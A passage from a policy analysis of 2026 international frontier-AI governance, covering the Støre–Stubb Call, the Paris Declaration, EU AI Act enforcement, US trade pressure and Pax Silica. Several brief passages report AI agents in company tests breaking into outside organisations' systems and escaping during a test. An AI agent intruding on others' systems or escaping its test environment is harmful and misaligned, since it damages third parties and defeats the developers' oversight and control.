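Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face contained the breach and alerted law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

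Researchers inside AI companies were also warning about the speed of development. In NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

### The three demands

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders made three demands:

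- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

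The leaders asked others to do more than they promised to do themselves. Only a government can make testing mandatory for a company's competitors, and the signatories did not commit to passing such a law. The help with expertise and testing might have attracted poorer countries, but it was meant for every region, whether or not its governments signed. It therefore adds nothing to X, the part of the participation condition that depends on membership.

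Twenty-one leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 20 countries has a company at the front of AI development.

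The Call remains open to leaders of other countries, but it is unclear whether any joined in the days after its launch. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, counted 22. Twenty-two people signed at the launch, or 21 without von der Leyen, so these counts are weak evidence of new endorsements.

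### How the leaders recruited one another

Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) described the recruitment in their Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. Støre texted Canada's Mark Carney and recalled getting an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was also urging the UN Security Council to take up AI, which the Council did on 23 September.

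A prime minister who can agree in ten minutes probably expects the commitment to impose little burden. Canada had no frontier company to restrain, and the text required no legislation. Private recruitment also meant that no government had to commit publicly before the others, and each leader could expect to appear alongside others on the published list. Similarly, the ozone treaty's early members knew that its obligations would not take effect until enough others had ratified.

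The organisers did not expect the United States to join them. Leaders and their aides told the Journal that Washington was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving the US stock market and economic growth. Støre summed up President Trump's position: "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". In New York the day after the Call appeared, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

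### Carney's "technology stability" body

Carney wanted something more permanent than a statement. He proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints for AI.

In June Carney had favoured a different arrangement. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, at a G7 lunch attended by Trump, the heads of those two companies proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it. By September Carney was working with governments that were prepared to act without the United States.

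Carney then took his case to China, where he met President Xi Jinping on 17 November, the day before he spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Canada's account of the meeting recorded an agreement to strengthen cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Carney suggested methods for monitoring AI and a way for countries to share lessons from incidents. In his summit remarks, he called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

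The proposed name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The G20, a group of large economies, created that board after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States and China belong to it, and its recommendations are not legally binding. If Carney has a similar body in mind, a government would give up little by joining, and the body's usefulness would depend on whether the two leading AI states took part.

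Canada was still campaigning for the body in December. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wanted governments to set something up very quickly.

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration followed the Call by seven weeks. Macron hosted the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, and about 50 people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. This time companies signed as well as governments. The table lists their main promises, taken from the full text on Government.nl.

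| Subject | Governments | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a common framework with companies and researchers | Help build it, and support outside evaluation where appropriate |
| Disclosure | Publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive | Also disclose what models can do, their limits and their known risks |
| Emergencies | Develop incident reporting and early warning systems | Help develop them, and be able to shut down models under their control |
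| Accountability | Recognise the need for clear liability law, including for harm across borders | Work on internal governance with independent oversight |
| Whistleblowers | Offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers |

The declaration is weaker than the Call on testing. The leaders had asked in September for mandatory tests before release, but the developers in Paris promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company satisfied with its current practice could probably keep it. The declaration also leaves out the proposed international institution. Its signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. No public record shows who asked for the softer terms, but anyone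 who wanted companies to sign had a reason to offer them.

The shutdown promise goes further than the Call because it covers models during training and internal use. Tests before release would miss an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing. But a developer can shut down only the copies it controls, and several signatories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers acknowledged that users can remove the safeguards from such models but made no specific promise to prevent it.

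### Who signed, and who was missing

The number of signatories depends on the date of the list. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also listed ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, the AI safety group founded by Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch government's list of 10 November added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine states, and omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

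Only five countries had signed both texts by then: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The other 15 countries behind the Call, including Germany, Singapore and Spain, were missing from the Dutch list. They had already endorsed stronger language on testing, so they had no obvious reason to object to the Paris text. Some may not have been at the meeting, and the declaration remained open to them.

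The press ignored those 15. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and Stanciuc both named the United States, China, Google and Meta as the important absentees. Any embarrassment from staying out therefore fell on the governments and companies with the most to give up.

American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration that their own government had discussed but not signed. This was consistent with the industry's earlier requests. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

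Nichols gives no explanation from Google or Meta. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division, had joined Amodei in proposing the American-led alliance in June, so Google's absence doesn't show that it opposes international rules. Google may prefer an agreement that includes its home government, but that is a guess.

### What a company can promise without its government

A frontier company can do much of what the declaration describes without anyone's permission, including letting outsiders test its models, publishing the results and installing a means of shutting the models down. For these purposes, OpenAI's signature matters more than Sierra Leone's. Because the declaration is not binding, even an American signature would not have forced OpenAI to do any of this.

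The signatories also need a government to supply safety standards, because they promised strict compliance with those "established or recognized by competent national authorities". For an American company, the obvious authority is the US government. If it recognises only weak standards, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep this promise without changing much.

The US government can also stop a company from keeping its commitments. The June order against Anthropic applied even to non-Americans living in the United States, as Chan reported. A similar order could prevent the company from giving foreign evaluators the access it promised to support in Paris.

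The whistleblower promise has the same weakness. Nine governments agreed to offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and the US government made no such promise to their employees.

Above all, a company cannot bind its competitors. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted neutral guidance, backed by government, that would hold all of them to the same rules and verify that they were complying. A simple condition expresses the problem. A company keeps a costly promise if

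b ≥ c(1 − r).

Here b is what the company gains by keeping the promise, such as a better reputation or fewer accidents, and c is the business it would lose by restraining itself alone. The share of its competitors that it trusts to do the same is r. If b is 2 and c is 5, in arbitrary units, r must be at least 0.6. With Google, Meta and the Chinese companies outside the declaration, r may well be lower than that. An American law with inspections would raise r considerably, although Chinese rivals would still be free to ignore it.

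American regulators can penalise companies that deceive consumers, so openly breaking a promise might carry some legal risk, though a promise to support evaluation "where appropriate" is hard to break openly.

### The missing limits and the sponsors' defence

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every signatory must stop. Governments might agree, for example, that no company may release a model that gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Without shared limits, each company still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

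The text sets no deadlines, and Nichols pointed out that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments. The versions also differ slightly on checking compliance. The French text, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text both include "verification" among the matters that urgently need results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits the word.

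Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar objection in September. He welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for serious harm and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. This would work even when a company's home government abstains, because each country controls access to its own market. Brookings (2026) had argued after the June summit that the G7 should accept the companies' offer of standards but make those standards enforceable.

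Macron defended the result by citing the participants' agreement to independent and public evaluation, shared alerts about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", which seems overstated, since the United States took part but did not sign. The signatories described their ambition as laying foundations.

Støre and Stubb also presented their text as a first step. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Stubb encouraged UN members to work towards institutions that could set standards and monitor verification. Støre insisted that the most advanced models should be developed only at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

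A better argument for starting this way than any they made is that governments cannot enforce a limit on a dangerous ability until they agree how to measure it, and a common evaluation framework would give them an agreed method. Shared definitions of incidents would also make it harder for a company to dismiss an accident as trivial. But this defends the declaration only if the signatories produce the framework and definitions, and without a deadline it will be hard to tell when they have failed.

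### Whether staying outside became more expensive

Neither text created a material cost for non-signatories. Some signatories have the means to impose one, such as Dutch control over the machines that make advanced chips, but they did not tie those means to either text.

The diplomatic cost to the United States also looks small. France included the US Treasury Secretary in the November meeting even though Trump had rejected international AI governance seven weeks earlier. Within a week of that meeting, the United States had its own San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Its signatories included Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). All five had signed either the Call or the Paris Declaration, and the American absence did not stop them from joining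 the US declaration. Similarly, Carney offered China closer cooperation eight days after it failed to sign in Paris.

Dependence on American technology helps to explain this caution, because governments that fear losing access to American models are in a weak position to punish the United States over a declaration. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told Chan that countries cut off from advanced models could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". Carney has said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

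The American companies' signatures could create a domestic cost for the administration. They weaken the argument that international safety commitments must hurt American industry, and a member of Congress could use them against the administration. No available evidence shows that any member did so, or that the companies pressed the government to sign.

Britain provides the best hint that staying out of the Call hurt a country diplomatically. Its government had not signed, and in the same week the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. A country with that ambition would lose credibility by staying outside a text that its neighbours and several leading companies had signed. Britain did join the Paris Declaration, but the declaration's weaker terms may explain Britain's change, and Japan's, just as well.

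### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

After the Paris meeting, Britain intended to take international AI norms to the 2027 G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). It has started to look for partners, and on 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to identify ways their countries' AI initiatives could reinforce cooperation in international forums. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

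The United States, China and India all belong to the G20 and signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration. They could ignore a text that Norway and Finland circulated by phone, but as G20 members they would have to respond to a British draft. But G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, so the United States could block the draft or demand a weaker one. A host that wants an agreement during its own presidency has a strong incentive to give way, as India had in New Delhi.

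Britain could instead publish a stricter text with whichever members would sign. The American and Chinese absences would be more conspicuous there than they were in Paris, but Britain would risk a quarrel with the United States, on which it depends for its most capable AI models.

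## The European Union's AI Act and access to its market

The leaders behind the Call and the Paris Declaration could only ask American companies to let outsiders test their models. The European Union can make such duties a condition of selling in its 27 member countries, even if a company's home government objects. Neither the United States nor China agreed to the EU's AI Act, but since August 2025 its rules for general-purpose models have applied equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and their French competitor Mistral. Unlike the ozone treaty's trade ban, the Act applies to companies rather than countries, so a firm from any country can sell in the EU if it complies.

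### What the Act requires of foreign companies

The Act applies to companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Cooley notes. It also covers foreign providers if organisations in the EU use their systems' output, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies often build products on it. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. A provider based outside the EU must usually also appoint a representative there.

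The Act places further duties on companies whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. These companies must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most treaty proposals set lower thresholds.

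The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU could therefore be fined up to 30% of its annual EU revenue. The AI Office can also commission evaluations with access to source code, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. In extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, according to its spokesman Thomas Regnier (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

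In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the AI Omnibus. The new law postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, education and credit decisions, but did not change the main duties and dates for general-purpose models.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
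| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual content without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

### Who signed the Code of Practice

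The Act leaves many details undefined, such as what counts as an adequate risk assessment. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets companies that sign it prove that they comply with the Act by following the code. It promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance in other ways. This benefit is small and goes only to signatories. The Act still binds companies that refuse to sign, so they cannot free-ride as a government outside a treaty can.

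Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. Among the companies with the most advanced models, the Commission's list in September 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta may also have declined to sign because its models were open-weight, which would have made it hard to monitor how people used them. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules as overreach. Google shared some of these concerns but signed, warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. DeepSeek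 and Alibaba do not appear to have explained why they did not sign.

### What happened to those that refused

Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies have faced no public penalty. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office now expects companies to have signed the code or met the same standards another way.

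In its safety requests, the Commission asked some AI providers how they prevent the theft of their models, what access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients but told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had not sent the requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published their training summaries or had ignored informal enquiries. A company that does not answer a formal request can eventually be fined for that alone.

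Signing did not exempt companies from investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had requested more information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

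The OpenAI case also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which regulates models that companies place on the EU market. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers extend. If those powers cover only released models, the EU can control what a company sells to Europeans but has little power over accidents in an American laboratory.

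The AI Office may also have too few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

### What leaving the market would cost

Frontier companies rarely publish their European revenue, but user numbers give a rough idea. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide. The two figures count different things, but they suggest a European share of around 15%. Meta told investors that 16% of its 2024 revenue, or about $26 billion, came from Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

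A company can comply with the Act, leave the EU, or stay and ignore the rules. Let R be its worldwide revenue, e the EU's share of that revenue, f the profit it makes on each euro or dollar of sales, and C the yearly cost of complying. Let p be the chance that the Commission imposes the maximum fine in a given year. Complying is better than leaving when

efR ≥ C,

and better than ignoring the rules when

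0.03pR ≥ C.

An invented company with R = $20 billion, e = 0.15 and f = 0.4 would lose $1.2 billion a year in profit by leaving the EU market. If compliance needs 200 specialists at $500,000 each, C is $100 million, so staying is clearly worthwhile. The maximum fine is $600 million, so ignoring the rules costs more than following them only if p exceeds one in six. The size of the market is enough to keep the company in Europe, but the company will comply only if it expects the Commission to enforce the Act.

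The staffing estimate is probably too high for OpenAI or Anthropic, which already test their models for dangerous abilities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so they would do some of the work even without the EU's rules. Lawsuits may be the larger expense, because a summary of training data could help a publisher sue for copyright infringement, and losing a single case could cost more than the compliance staff.

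The calculation also leaves out partial withdrawal. Meta earns most of its European revenue from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so it can withhold one AI model and keep almost all of that $26 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models, which may partly explain why they signed and Meta did not, although Google also relies on advertising and signed.

### Products that reached Europe late

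Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU, but the best-known cases began before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot until July 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple held back its AI features for the iPhone, blaming the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms, and then released them the following spring.

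In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The immediate dispute was about whether privacy law let Meta train AI on Europeans' posts. Its licences for these models then excluded individuals and companies based in the EU, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with them. A company in Boston could therefore build on the models and sell the result in Berlin, in competition with local developers who were not allowed to do the same. Meta gave the models away, so it lost no licence fees by withholding them.

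European customers lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 because an American order barred foreigners from using them. None of these cases shows a company leaving Europe because of the AI Act, although the prospect of the Act may have contributed to Meta's complaint about unpredictability.

### American threats over European digital rules

The US government has no vote on the Act, but it can retaliate against the EU for enforcing it. Since 2025 it has used trade threats and diplomatic pressure against several European digital laws.

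| Date | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | President Trump orders officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and rules on US technology companies | EU digital laws and national digital taxes |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU objects to the draft Code of Practice | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens further tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and regulation |
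| December 2025 | The State Department bars Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from the country | Rules on online content |
| June 2026 | Trump threatens 100% tariffs | New digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a trade investigation | Fines on US technology companies |

Only the April 2025 objection concerned the AI rules specifically. The June 2026 tariff threat applied to imports from EU countries planning new taxes on technology companies' revenue, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

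The July threat followed a fine under the Digital Markets Act. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 American lawmakers urged Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into the EU's technology rules. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Section 301 lets the government impose tariffs when it finds that foreign practices unfairly burden American commerce. It is unclear whether officials formally opened the investigation.

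US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google alone had exceeded 2% of the EU budget. But retaliatory US tariffs would fall largely on companies with no part in the dispute. A trade consultant quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) warned that European exporters outside technology could suffer most.

The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on that trade would raise up to €5.3 billion a year, six times the fine on Google. American importers would pay part of it, so carrying out the threat would cost the United States too. Even so, a Commission official deciding whether to fine an AI company has to consider what a retaliatory tariff might cost German carmakers.

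Such threats have worked elsewhere. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and within days Canada dropped the tax to restart them. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than the EU has.

In November 2026 the United States also proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative based the proposal on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not on the AI Act (USTR, 2026).

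### What the EU delayed, and why

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, nine months after Trump's order on tariffs. Five days later, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested in Brussels that a softer approach to digital rules could bring relief from steel tariffs. Because of this timing, some people see the delay proposed in the Omnibus as a concession to Washington.

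The documented reasons for the new deadlines came from within the EU. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators rushed the law through so that the new deadlines would take effect before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply. The technical standards for those rules were late, and by March only eight member countries had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point. In July 2025, more than forty European executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

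The law's content also suggests that American pressure was not its main cause. The delay helps banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, while OpenAI and Anthropic still face the full rules for advanced models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. Legislators signed it on 8 July, two weeks before the dispute over Google's fine, so the threat made in that dispute cannot have caused it. Earlier threats may have strengthened the case for appearing flexible, but no public document establishes that they did.

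Pressure would be harder to detect if it made the Commission reluctant to use its powers. The AI Office sent its information requests a month after Trump announced his investigation, so he did not stop enforcement altogether. But such requests are unlikely to provoke a tariff, and no fine under the general-purpose rules has followed so far.

### Whether European rules spread or weaken

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules abroad through its market. In her account, a company adopts EU rules worldwide when the market is too large to abandon, the regulator is capable and strict, customers cannot move away, and separate versions of the product would cost more than a single compliant one.

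Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a safety evaluation done for the AI Office, or protection against theft, covers the same model that Americans and Indians use. Companies can easily confine the effect of other duties to Europe, for example by labelling a chatbot only there or by excluding European developers from a licence. Facebook did something similar in 2018, when it moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones just before a strict EU privacy law took effect.

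Other governments can also copy the Act's text, which costs companies less than complying with separate national rules. Suppose a country that accounts for 1% of the hypothetical company's revenue wrote its own rules, also with a $100 million compliance cost. Leaving would cost the company only $80 million in profit, so it would do better to leave. If the country adopted the EU's rules instead, the company would already have done most of the compliance work and would do better to stay. Middle powers that could not regulate frontier companies alone can therefore do so by adopting a large market's rules.

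On the opposing view, a leading AI state can put so much pressure on the EU over enforcement that the rules matter little. In the earlier inequality, American pressure lowers p but doesn't change e. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected fine drops from $180 million to $60 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of complying. The company stays in Europe and remains a signatory to the code, but it has reason to do as little as it can.

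The Google case supports both views. The Commission imposed the fine after seventeen months of American threats, so the threats did not stop it from acting. But the Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which is more than $35 billion for Google's parent company, and the Commission imposed less than 3% of that. It may have been wary of tariffs, or it may have thought the offence did not merit a larger fine.

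China has had less reason than the United States to retaliate over the EU's AI rules, because Chinese developers appear to have less at stake in Europe than American developers do. Chinese developers are also harder to punish, since the Commission can seize or recall little from a company with open-weight models and no European office.

The Act has not moved either government closer to an international agreement. Without Washington's consent, the EU changed what American companies document, test and report. Washington responded by defending its companies against European digital rules. This is easier than defending itself against a treaty's penalty for non-members, because it can threaten the EU's exports and doesn't have to argue that it should be free to stay out of the treaty.

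## Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries that supply the chips, minerals, energy and money that AI depends on. China founded a rival organisation seven months later. Neither limits what frontier companies may build, but a government considering a safety agreement also has to think about its supply of AI technology, most of which comes from the United States and China.

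### What Pax Silica members promise

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, explained its purpose to the Financial Times. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports him as saying that one country may design a chip, a second may build the equipment to make it and a third may handle the shipping. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment needs. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, which it suspended after talks with Washington. Pax Silica followed within weeks.

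The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and nonbinding. Members intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and cooperate to keep sensitive technology from untrusted parties. In return, they "will endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't specify a number of chips, a deadline or a penalty for leaving.

A government gives up little by signing, and membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, according to Helberg's remarks in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*. India signed in February, on the last day of its own AI summit, which was sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. Ten more signatories joined at a summit in Washington in June: five Latin American countries (Panama, Chile, Argentina, El Salvador and Costa Rica), Kazakhstan,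 the EU and three EU members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) put the total at 24 in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

That total implies 14 members before the summit, but in May *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) had described Norway as the fifteenth member. Some counts probably include governments that attended meetings without signing.

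The funding is modest. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The most concrete project, for which the department proposed up to $50 million, is a system for checking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning in Panama. Helberg said it would "reduce friction" in shipping technology between trusted partners, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). In March, when announcing a separate group of Pax Silica investors, he had drawn a lesson for AI from the Iran war, which stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks.

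### The June summit and the November declaration

At the June summit, the US government presented Pax Silica as an alternative to global rules on AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations or in China's new organisation. Helberg told governments that they did not need to build every layer of the technology at home and should aim for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs alongside trusted partners.

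The United States also issued a Declaration on AI Opportunity, which commits its signatories to favour growth over strict regulation. Landau said it had more than 20 supporters. The State Department published a list of nearly three dozen nations the next day, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Tanner and colleagues count 35 signatories, including the United States.

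The administration objected to international bodies that set frameworks for AI, but it did not oppose all cooperation on risk. That same month, a senior State Department official said that Washington was discussing some "real-world harms" with allies (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

The EU's experience suggests that Pax Silica requires little of its members, because joining this American coalition did not oblige the EU to give up its own rules. The Commission signed the founding declaration for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Five weeks later, it gained the power to fine American AI companies under the AI Act.

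A smaller group went further on 15 November with the San Francisco Declaration. The State Department's text has ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, had reported nine. Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, but it is unclear whether they did.

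The ten governments agreed on definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- the security and resilience of technology

The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted. Any restriction on outsiders would need a later decision. The declaration's passages on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfer are almost certainly aimed at China, though it does not name China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the ten signatories "an exclusive small circle" and argued that excluding China would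 make their own companies lose customers and would slow innovation.

### How Washington rations chips

Pax Silica's promise of access is vague, but the US Commerce Department has detailed rules on who may buy advanced American chips. Since October 2023 it has required licences for sales to China and some forty other countries, including the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan. Japan and Germany could buy without a licence.

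In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the whole world into three tiers.

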